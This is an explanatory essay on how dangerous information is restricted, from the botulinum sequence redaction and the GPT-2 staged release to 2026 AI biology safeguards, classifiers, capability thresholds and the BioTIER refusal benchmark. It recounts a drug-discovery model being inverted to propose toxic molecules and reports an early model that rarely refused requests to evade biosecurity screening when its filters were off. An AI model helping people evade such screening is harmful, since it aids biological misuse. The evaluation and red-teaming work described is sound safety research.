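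When CDC and Wisconsin scientists tested the strain, they found that Johnson was right. The toxin was a natural hybrid, and an antitoxin already in the national stockpile neutralized it completely in mice and in cell cultures. Susan Maslanka of the CDC, who led the study, told CIDRAP her guess was that the California team had found otherwise because it used an older and possibly weaker military antitoxin. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence on 11 December 2014, 14 months after the redacted papers. The full study of the antitoxins followed in June 2015.

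The editors had promised to release the sequence when an antitoxin existed, and one had existed all along. The main reason nobody knew this was that the CDC lacked the strain it needed, not that the sequence was redacted. The agency had been asking for the strain for about two years before the journal published anything. But Johnson said he could have studied the toxin properly if he had been given the gene, so sharing the sequence privately might have revealed the mistake sooner.

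The California department's explanations are hard to reconcile. In 2013 its scientists believed the sequence posed "an immediate and unusually serious risk to society", as David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote in an editorial. In NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), the department defended its slowness by saying "there was no immediate threat". If the sequence was as dangerous as the scientists believed, testing the antitoxins was urgent.

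Paul Keim, the NSABB's former chair, praised Arnon's team for recognizing the danger and the journal for publishing a warning without the details. But he thought other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and could have received the sequence under confidentiality agreements. To prevent abuse by academic rivals, he suggested putting a disinterested third party in charge of the data or setting a date for its release.

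### A precedent without rules

On 31 December 2013, before most of these problems became public, six current and former NSABB members, including Keim and Relman, published an editorial on the case, *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (Casadevall, Enquist, Imperiale and colleagues, 2013). They wrote that they knew of no earlier life sciences paper redacted for security reasons. There may have been unrecorded cases. Relman told CIDRAP that he imagined scientists had quietly withheld dangerous results "not infrequently".

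The six commended the journal for doing what the board had first recommended for the H5N1 papers. They also raised questions, several of which anticipated later problems. The journal had not settled who counted as a responsible scientist, how such people would get the data, who would preserve it, or when the restriction would end. The six did not know whether the redaction complied with export controls, and were not aware that the responsible departments had formally reviewed it.

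Relman also argued, in a separate editorial, that withholding data only delays its spread, and that it endangers research if done "casually, arbitrarily, or frequently". David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, did not think he had set a strong precedent and wanted to judge each case separately. Casadevall thought that approach was weak because journals often lacked the expertise to make such judgments. In 2014 he and several other editors called for a national board to assess papers for security risks.

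### Bostrom's types of hazard

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already tried to describe the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which covers only true information and classifies the risks partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, because a capable person can work out the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible can create a hazard.

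An attention hazard can arise even when all the ideas and data are already public. An attacker has to find a good method among countless ways to do harm, and experts who discuss their worst fears make that search easier. Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

In Bostrom's terms, redacting the botulinum sequence removed a data hazard but may have increased an attention hazard, because the journal announced that the sequence was too dangerous to print. His categories can help an editor notice such effects, but they don't settle whether to publish. He deliberately left open how common and serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information.

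### Why biosecurity rules suit information poorly

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, by Gregory Lewis and four colleagues, applied the idea to biology in 2019. They argued that biosecurity practice still concentrated on physical materials, although information was increasingly the greater worry. A freezer of virus samples has a location and an owner, and a regulator can list its contents. Useful biological information usually builds on earlier published work, and much of it could help both a drug developer and an attacker. American policy used lists of agents and experiments, but dangerous findings could fall outside them.

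The danger also depends on who might use the information. Publishing something easy to discover adds little risk if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, because they probably know it already. It may be dangerous if there are many unskilled attackers who would never have worked it out, and a list of pathogens cannot account for this difference.

Lewis and colleagues gave two historical examples of well-meant statements that backfired. When countries renounced biological weapons in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and began its own program. American alarm about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one. Both were attention hazards, and neither involved technical detail that a censor could have removed.

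The first of three proposals in "Information Hazards in Biotechnology" (2019) is to predict which work will produce hazardous information before anyone does it. This would have helped little in the botulinum case, which began with a sick baby rather than a planned experiment. The paper's advice on judging risk is more useful there. It recommends asking how much a finding adds to what is already widely available, and whether it is the hardest missing piece of a larger puzzle. It also advises that uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more cautious, and that information which reduces the uncertainty is very valuable. In California these last two pieces of advice conflicted, because caution about sharing the strain delayed the tests that would have resolved the uncertainty.

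The paper's next proposal is to describe how, and how much, the information would help good and bad actors in particular scenarios. Its worst case for the botulinum toxin was a new weapon of terror, since even state programs had struggled to spread toxins widely. This favored at least limited disclosure. The mousepox result could conceivably have contributed to a vaccine-resistant smallpox, which would endanger civilization, so the case for publishing it had to be much stronger.

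Finally, they proposed disclosing information in the way that most disadvantages plausible bad actors. For example, someone might verify who receives it, or publish a discovery without pointing out how to misuse it. For H5N1, they counted nature as one of the bad actors, since withholding the mutations would make it harder to watch for them in wild viruses.

### A test for withholding

These proposals imply that withholding information is justified if the extra harm bad actors could do with it is greater than what defenders and researchers would lose without it.

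Invented numbers for the imaginary paper on spotted ferns illustrate the test. Suppose 20 vandals want to get infected ferns past the garden centers' inspection and need to know which strain it misses. Half of those who learn the strain's name will succeed, and each will ruin 1,000 ferns. If the name is available nowhere else, printing it will ruin 20 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10,000 ferns. Leaving it out will delay the repair of the inspection, and the strain will ruin 4,000 ferns as it spreads naturally. Withholding the name therefore does less damage, and the authors should withhold it.

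Now suppose an old gardening magazine mentioned the strain, and 16 of the 20 vandals would find the article. Only the other four would depend on the paper, and two of them would succeed, so printing the name would lead to 2,000 more ruined ferns. If the test's makers would not find the article, withholding the name would still lead to the loss of 4,000 ferns, so the authors should publish it.

In general, the extra harm is *N* × (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*, where *N* is the number of bad actors, *a* is the share who would find the information elsewhere, *s* is the chance that a bad actor with the information succeeds, and *h* is the harm each success causes. With these numbers, withholding is no longer worthwhile if more than 60 percent of the vandals could find the name elsewhere.

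But people often forget to ask whether defenders would find it too. If the test makers also had an 80 percent chance of seeing the magazine, withholding would lose an average of only 800 ferns and would again be the better choice. The authors could also give the name to the main test makers in confidence. If nobody leaked it, this might save all but 500 of the 4,000 ferns.

| Where the strain's name is available | Ferns lost by printing it | Ferns lost by withholding it | Better choice |
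|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere else | 10,000 | 4,000 | Withhold |
| In a magazine that 80% of vandals, but no test makers, would find | 2,000 | 4,000 | Publish |
| In a magazine that 80% of vandals and 80% of test makers would find | 2,000 | 800 | Withhold |
| In a magazine that 80% of vandals would find, and privately with the main test makers | 2,000 | 500 | Withhold |

Attackers looking for a weakness may find an obscure article that defenders would miss because they don't know there is a problem. It is therefore not enough to say that something is "already in the literature".

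The extra harm from publishing the new botulinum toxin's sequence depended almost entirely on the claim that antitoxins did not work against it. Scientists already had the sequences of the older types, so the new one would otherwise have offered an attacker little more. Withholding it was also unusually harmful because so few defenders had the data.

Nobody has real numbers of this kind for a dangerous pathogen. Engel-Glatter noted in *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu* that estimating the chance of misuse requires knowing attackers' training, intentions and resources, which only intelligence agencies might know. The test still helps show which facts a decision depends on. Uplift trials of AI models later made a similar comparison, between people with a model's help and people without it.

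### Does published text matter much?

Some scholars think *s*, the chance of success with the information, is usually tiny. They emphasize tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by working in a laboratory and cannot fully write down. Kathleen Vogel, in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013), used the synthetic poliovirus of 2002 as an example. She found that one preparation step depended on a trained sense of how the material should look, and that people without this skill failed even with written instructions and free access to materials. Poliovirus specialists also found the skill hard to acquire.

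Engel-Glatter concluded from this kind of evidence that withholding methods does not reduce the threat of bioterrorism. The fern example shows why that could be true. If only one in 20 vandals who knew the strain's name could use it, publishing the name would lead to the loss of at most 1,000 ferns, and the authors should publish it even if the name were available nowhere else. Defenders mostly work in laboratories and already have the skills to use published methods that a novice could not.

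The argument is weaker for attackers who already have the skills. The government's suspect in the anthrax letters was a microbiologist, and someone like that might lack only a published method. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that written information can also sometimes replace skill or other resources. They thought tacit knowledge might be an important barrier to misuse, but that it could weaken as science became more accessible.

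Revill and Jefferson accept parts of both arguments. They think that neglecting tacit knowledge has distorted people's view of the threat, but also that information and communications technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge. How far this has gone is an empirical question that Vogel's work does not settle. According to NC State's *The Devil’s in the Details*, she did not think synthetic biology was ripe for terrorists to exploit, but she found large gaps in what anyone knew about how its laboratory work is actually done.

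## 2018–2022: AI researchers try withholding their own work

Tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to misusing software than to misusing a laboratory method. A biologist who reads about a new technique may need months of practice to repeat it, but anyone with a suitable computer and some programming skill can run an AI model that someone else has trained. In the 2010s AI researchers nevertheless put a large share of their work online, often with the source code. When they withheld something, they usually wanted to protect a commercial idea or stop rivals from publishing first.

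Between 2018 and 2022, a few AI researchers withheld work because others might misuse it. They pointed to biology, which had argued about the same problem, but took most of their methods from computer security. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually follow a practice called responsible or coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software company, wait while it prepares a patch, and then publish the flaw.

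### The 2018 report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a workshop in Oxford the year before. Its 26 authors included academics, OpenAI staff and a member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They looked about five years ahead and worried mostly about automated hacking, drones, surveillance, faked voices and propaganda.

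"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) recommended that AI researchers import practices from fields with "more mature methods for addressing dual-use concerns, such as computer security". It again drew on computer security when it discussed whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings, using the disclosure of software flaws as the precedent. It also borrowed red teaming from computer security and the military, where a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

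Biology served mainly as an example of how to debate restrictions. Brundage and colleagues warned that companies might use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and wanted anyone who restricted research to explain why in public. They wrote that the biosecurity debate over gain-of-function research "provides a model of the kind of discussion we see as healthy", and praised Asilomar as a case of leading scientists taking responsibility. They did not propose copying the federal DURC rules.

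The report also described risk assessment before publication as "the norm" in biotechnology and computer security. That overstated the practice in biology, where few of the journals that answered Resnik's survey had a written policy. An appendix more accurately noted that biologists restrict very few papers, whereas delayed publication is common in computer security. Restrictions would burden AI research little if the field turned out like biology, but if it turned out like computer security, it would need new institutions to manage them. The appendix described a possible institution that would hold papers back until safeguards were ready while letting the authors keep the credit, which resembles Breit's arrangement for fission papers in 1940.

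Brundage and colleagues suggested two ways of restricting access without complete secrecy. A developer could keep a model on its own computers and let customers send it requests, while limiting how fast they used it and forbidding harmful uses. Or researchers could share risky results only with organizations that met agreed security standards, as companies already did with information about cyberattacks. Some people at the workshop disliked the implications of the first idea because they thought the greatest danger from AI was the concentration of power in a few organizations.

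### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, soon faced a real decision of this kind. On 14 February 2019, they and four colleagues announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. About half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

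OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would release a technical paper on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, but not the training data, the training code or the full model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

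The announcement said that biotechnology and cybersecurity had "long had active debates about responsible publication". But the team called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", which is the computer security term. The announcement mentioned no biological policy, board or paper, so biology's only documented influence on the decision is as an example of a field that had debated publication.

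The NSABB had wanted the H5N1 papers to leave out their methods, whereas OpenAI published an account of its method and withheld the trained model. This made some sense, because training a large model took money and computing power that many potential misusers lacked.

MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI began calling its approach a "staged release" in May, three months after announcing that it was withholding the model. OpenAI then released larger and larger versions. A model's size is the number of learned numbers it contains, called parameters or weights, and larger models usually write better.

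| Date | Largest version available to everyone | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters (8% of full size) | Published the technical paper |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Shared larger versions privately with research partners |
| August 2019 | 774 million | Published a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion (full size) | Released the code and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

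### What happened while it waited

OpenAI had admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. In its six-month update in August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of the full size. That same month, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in *The Batch*, pointed out that neither had a background in language modeling.

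The research partners used the time to test the larger models. A Cornell team found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 articles from among the better samples, as a propagandist might. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism.

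OpenAI found that it could detect the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but thought a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. If a website received 1,000 posts, ten of them written by a machine, a detector that was right 95 percent of the time about both kinds would catch nine or ten of the machine-written posts, but it would also wrongly flag about 50 posts written by people.

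These results showed that people could misuse GPT-2 and would be hard to catch. OpenAI still released the full model in November, giving several reasons. Cornell's readers had given it a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing.

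The lack of known misuse is weak evidence about whether the delay was necessary. Criminals may have had no use for the smaller versions, or they may have used them without anyone noticing. People who download a model can run it unobserved, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The lack of known misuse also does not show that the delay worked, since nobody knows what criminals would have done with the full model in February.

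### Critics and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe traced many of the critics' arguments to computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his team later published a language model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but thought they were a reason for openness. He wrote that, as with software flaws, researchers needed the tools to expose misuse and guard against it.

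Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, to study how to detect it. They published the code but at first gave the larger weights only to researchers who emailed them. Several months later, they released those weights to everyone. Zellers argued that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, and that defenders needed to know what they were facing.

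Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that companies often got only about a month to repair a software flaw, so OpenAI's delay of many months was hard to justify. He and Cohen had replicated GPT-2 to show that partial publication was futile. They made their point, but they also illustrated a drawback of secrecy that Bostrom had described, because OpenAI's refusal to release the model made it worthwhile to release a copy. Another complaint was that other researchers could not properly check OpenAI's results without the code and training details.

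OpenAI's best answer was that it had never promised to keep GPT-2 secret. A temporary delay can be useful if someone uses the time, and the Cornell and Middlebury studies suggest that OpenAI's partners did. Following OpenAI's example, the AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs and the Grover team all held back larger models for a while. This was more cooperation than Szilard got from the French physicists in 1939. However, when OpenAI recommended staged release to others, it was judging the success of its own experiment.

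*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed improving staged release by having a neutral third party choose who receives early access. If the developer chooses, an outside auditor may worry about losing access after an unflattering report. Keim had suggested a disinterested third party for the botulinum sequence for much the same reason, but the AI proposal grew out of concerns about auditing.

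A developer also has to keep the later stages secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### When does publishing help attackers more?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford doubted that lessons about software flaws applied to AI. They compared what a publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders, as in the marginal-value test for the imaginary ferns. They drew partly on biology, citing "Information Hazards in Biotechnology" and thanking its lead author, Lewis, for his comments.

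An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have made the discovery themselves or heard about it from other attackers. They also gain little if they cannot understand it, or if using it would take a great deal of other knowledge and equipment. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the discovery but not to make it.

A published idea is most useful to experts who had almost found it, while code helps people with less skill and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. By this reasoning, OpenAI's decision to publish its method but withhold the weights mainly hindered people with less money and expertise, and did little to hinder a capable government.

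A defender gains from a publication only if they did not already know about the problem. They also need a solution that exists, that somebody has the resources to find, and that people will actually adopt. The fields that Shevlane and Dafoe compared differ greatly in this respect:

- A programmer can often repair a software flaw completely within weeks, and an automatic update then delivers the patch to users.
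- In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The main remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.
- Research on how to make a dangerous virus may not lead to any defense, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against.
- Instructions for enriching uranium are useful for making a bomb but of no use for building a shelter.

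They thought AI was often closer to the harder cases, because many of its misuses exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. This worked because people recognize each other by voice, and no software update can change that. A bank could try to detect synthetic voices, but it might have to monitor its customers' calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also adapt. The Grover team found that once a detector had removed the fake articles it could recognize, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

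The defenders best placed to respond to misuse may also need the published research least. Companies such as Facebook, which have to deal with fake posts, employ many AI researchers who could discover the same things independently. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that the effect of publishing AI research on security would be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and that this would happen more often than in computer security.

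They had no measurements to support this, and they considered only security. Publication also spreads useful technology and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so it may be worthwhile even when it helps attackers more than defenders. Their criticism of the software analogy is stronger than their conclusion about AI. The argument that disclosure makes software safer depends on quick, cheap patches, so anyone who applies it to AI has to show that something similar exists for faked voices or propaganda. The same objection applies to rules borrowed from biology. A committee can delay a paper until an antitoxin is ready, but there may be nothing comparable to wait for when the danger is that people can no longer trust what they read.

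Shevlane and Dafoe's most disputable advice concerns researchers who expect another group to publish the same result soon. Critics of secrecy treat that expectation as a reason to go ahead. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ignore it and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This avoids a situation where everyone publishes because everyone else is about to. But restraint achieves little unless nearly everyone joins in. Several groups kept their copies of GPT-2 private, but two students undid that restraint by releasing theirs.

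### The Partnership on AI looks to the biosecurity board

OpenAI had begun discussing common rules with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and advocacy groups. The coalition studied a case from each of two older fields, the H5N1 dispute in biology and a pair of serious processor flaws in computer security. *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown* (2021) covers the processor case.

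*Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published by Partnership on AI in May 2021, made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power it used, and should routinely discuss harms. Heads of research groups should review those harms early and praise people who point them out. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences and set up a separate review for papers that may be too dangerous to publish in full.

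The coalition separated the last two tasks because authors would learn to describe only mild risks if reviewers rejected papers for describing serious ones. It wanted ordinary reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of risk, and a panel with wider expertise to decide what to do about the risk. That panel could ask for redactions, a staged release, or code access limited to vetted people. The coalition took these options from a 2019 paper on synthetic media, although the NSABB's 2007 framework had included similar ones.

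The coalition drew more openly on biology when it discussed unsolved problems. It encouraged AI researchers to consider whether they needed a body like the NSABB, and hoped they would not wait for a disaster like the anthrax letters before creating one. It saw two limits to the model. The NSABB is an American body, while AI research is international, and because the board had reversed its advice on H5N1, nobody knew whether the journals would have followed its first recommendation.

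This account of H5N1 omits probably the most useful lesson for AI, which is that redaction failed because there was no way to share the missing details. An AI advisory board would face the same problem if it recommended vetted access before anyone had built a vetting system.

The coalition also suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels that laboratories use. The comparison is loose, because biosafety levels cover how to contain an organism, not whether to publish a result. A higher level for AI might cover research on systems that impersonate people, make some activity vastly easier to do on a large scale, or threaten civil liberties. But researchers disagreed about what counted as risky, so conferences had no common standard.

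Partnership on AI also acknowledged that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding details for safety or to protect a valuable product. This problem matters less in academic biology, but many AI researchers work for companies. Brundage and colleagues had asked for public explanations in 2018 for this reason, though an explanation is less useful when the evidence for it is among the details withheld.

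### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The next prominent case concerned chemical weapons. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference on new technologies that might affect weapons control. For the 2021 conference, it asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI.

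The company used a model that proposed new molecules and normally helped chemists avoid toxic ones. Its scientists had not seriously considered misuse before. For the talk, they had the model look for toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced designs for deadly substances, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) gives the number of candidates as 40,000.

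These were computer predictions. The company made none of the substances, and a candidate may be impossible to make, or harmless. The experiment showed that a small team could quickly get a long list of suggestions from a tool it already had, but not that anyone could turn a suggestion into a weapon.

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, described the experiment. Two of the company's scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, wrote it with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, so specialists in weapons control were involved from an early stage. People at the conference gave them comments. One of the journal's reviewers was Carina Prunkl, who had studied how to get AI researchers to discuss the effects of their work.

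The researchers published their finding but withheld the list of molecules, an approach similar to the NSABB's first recommendation for the H5N1 papers. Redaction was much easier than it had been for the flu papers because the researchers made the decision without a government board and no health official needed the missing details to track an outbreak.

Urbina and his co-authors published their paper at all because they wanted to warn other companies. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to search for drugs. Hundreds of companies had similar software, and the researchers asked how many had considered that someone might misuse it. If most had not, someone had to explain the risk before they could start restricting access to their models.

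The warning was also an attention hazard, because a wide audience learned from extensive press coverage that a common research tool could be used to cause harm. The researchers could reasonably reply that a determined chemist could have thought of the idea alone, while the companies had apparently missed it. That reply depends on a guess about what attackers already knew.

Chris von Csefalvay, a critic of the paper, thought the danger was exaggerated. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), he called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. An attacker who can use a known poison has little need of 40,000 untested ones. The best counterargument is that a new substance might not appear on the lists governments use to control chemicals, though the attacker would still have to make it.

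American policy on dual-use research did not affect any of these decisions, although NIH grants had helped pay for the company's machine-learning software. The federal rules then covered neither chemical weapons nor computational research.

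## 2023–2026: Model refusals and the categories taken from pathogen policy

The drug-discovery researchers decided once what to leave out of their paper, but a chatbot's developer has to decide for every question, because a large language model writes a new answer each time. Nobody could check millions of answers by hand, so developers write general rules and build automatic systems to apply them. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading American developers made their rules on biology much stricter, and biosecurity researchers began to use categories from pathogen policy to classify what AI models can do and decide which questions they should answer.

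### How a refusal comes about

Developers usually start by writing a policy on which requests a model should refuse. They then train the model to follow it, for instance by rewarding it for declining forbidden requests and answering permitted ones. Suppose a company does not want its chatbot to help vandals get ferns with a leaf-spot disease past garden centers' inspections. After training, the chatbot might decline to name the strain that the inspection test misses but still explain how to treat an infected fern. It would probably also refuse to name the strain to a company that makes the test, because the vandal and the test maker could type the same words.

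Training is not fully reliable, so developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests, the model's answers or both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds them. Anthropic writes rules that separate forbidden content from allowed content, produces training examples based on those rules, and trains the classifier on the examples. When the classifier detects a forbidden biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which knows less biology, instead of letting Fable 5 answer. Anthropic calls this a "fallback", and it is milder than an ordinary refusal because the user still gets a reply.

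A developer can also check who is behind an account and loosen the filters for some customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones.

Training and filters can fail separately. In October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, early access to its GPT-6.2 Astra model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that when OpenAI turned the filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under similar conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that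 refused every request in the test. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

Versions with all their safeguards on had refused these requests throughout, so the filters would have made up for the failure in training. But ordinary users always face those filters and could not have discovered the failure. Outside testers could discover it only because OpenAI let them use a model without its usual protection.

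### From content moderation to capability thresholds

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 listed biological weapons as one of many risks, along with hate speech, advice on self-harm and disinformation. The company trained the model to refuse requests for what it called "disallowed content". This approach resembles content moderation on social media, where a moderator checks whether a piece of text breaks the platform's rules. OpenAI still used the phrase in 2025, when it described a new training method for GPT-5 as a way to prevent "disallowed content".

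In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI put rules based on a model's capabilities into effect alongside the content rules. Each company tests how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and strengthens the safeguards if the model reaches a set threshold. Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. That summer OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run programs, as "High" for biological and chemical capability. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. It soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating.

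The current models come under similar rules. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling model Sol are rated High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for that level and for the next one, "Critical".

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's two biological thresholds. The lower concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make a known kind of weapon. The higher, CB-2, concerns help for experts and help with new kinds of weapon. Google DeepMind uses a "critical capability level" with a lower alert threshold. According to Marshall and colleagues, the company judged that two predecessors of its current Gemini 4 model were below the critical level, though Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold. It added safeguards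 to both predecessors as a precaution.

Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what test result would have led to the opposite one. He complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the company collects a lot of data and then relies on "vibes". Federal auditors had made much the same criticism of the 2017 pathogen framework, which depended on what reviewers "reasonably anticipated". A company that sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results has even more room for judgment than a funding agency had.

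Testing a model before release also resembles reviewing an experiment before funding it, but the resemblance is not evidence that the companies copied the biological policy. Anthropic's explanation of its Fable 5 safeguards calls virology, toxicology and molecular design "dual-use", but does not mention the federal DURC policy, its list of agents or the NSABB. It cites the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment as evidence that dangerous users exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also applies the term outside biology, describing both biology and cybersecurity as "dual-use domains".

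Anthropic's rule also covers far more than the federal DURC policy of 2012. Most virology does not meet that policy's tests for DURC, but Anthropic's filter is meant to catch professional virology in general. The company's dual-use category is closer to the broad sense of "dual-use research" than to DURC. OpenAI's "disallowed content" and capability levels have no counterpart in the DURC policy.

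### Categories borrowed from pathogen policy

Researchers who design tests for AI models have borrowed from the biological policy more openly. Jaspreet Pannu of Stanford University and seven colleagues proposed a list of AI "capabilities of concern", meaning things a model can do that might contribute to a disaster. One of those colleagues, Thomas Inglesby, had questioned the benefits of the H5N1 studies before the Senate in 2012.

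*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the work, started from a 2018 National Academies report on synthetic biology, which listed the technical obstacles that made various kinds of misuse difficult. Pannu's group noted which of these obstacles AI might reduce. The published version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, took its categories from the May 2024 federal policy on DURC and enhanced pathogens. For each category of worrying experiment, it gave an example of an AI ability that might replace or speed up the laboratory work. For instance, the policy covers experiments that could help a virus evade immunity, so an evaluator would test whether a model could design the necessary changes. At the time, scientists had fully demonstrated only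 one of the listed abilities.

The group also tried to avoid a known weakness of the policy, which is that lists of named agents can give people a false sense of security. They wanted tests to cover what a model could do with any pathogen. They put the highest priority on pandemics, which the 2024 policy also treated most strictly. The group advised evaluators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax" because officials had found it so hard to restrict scientific information.

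This borrowing is documented, but it concerns tests of models, mostly specialized ones that work with genetic sequences and protein structures, rather than rules for what a chatbot should refuse. Pannu and colleagues wanted each test to have a threshold and a planned response agreed in advance. Restricting who could use the model was only one of several possible responses. They thought Anthropic's early threshold, a 25 percent gain in accuracy on weapons-related questions compared with using Google, was too general because it did not measure specific abilities.

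BioTIER, a benchmark SecureBio published in July 2026, applies pathogen policy to model refusals. Its 542 test prompts are divided into three tiers, one of which is named after DURC.

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody except specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

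SecureBio changed the meaning of DURC when it borrowed the term for BioTIER. Federal policy treated DURC as a rare exception, but in BioTIER it is the middle tier, below a more dangerous one, and includes general methods for engineering viruses that many laboratories use. Federal policy also judged a particular experiment by its likely effects, whereas BioTIER classifies topics that a user might ask about. Both are meant to allow qualified people to do this work under supervision.

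SecureBio's benchmark also labels prompts about select agents, the pathogens and toxins that American law regulates most strictly. This brings back the kind of list that Pannu's group wanted to avoid, though only as an extra label. Another 2026 benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues), took its risk labels partly from the Fink Report's seven classes of experiment.

These benchmarks can influence companies indirectly. SecureBio offers BioTIER to developers for testing before release and posts models' scores on a public tracker. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, though SecureBio says funders had no say over the prompts or the analysis.

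### BioTIER's test of 52 models

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the BioTIER prompts, and colleagues reviewed each prompt three times. Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues gave the prompts to 52 models from ten developers, asking every question ten times. If no filter blocked the response, three other AI models judged whether it contained the substance of what the prompt requested. A response that did counted as an answer even if it began with a stern warning.

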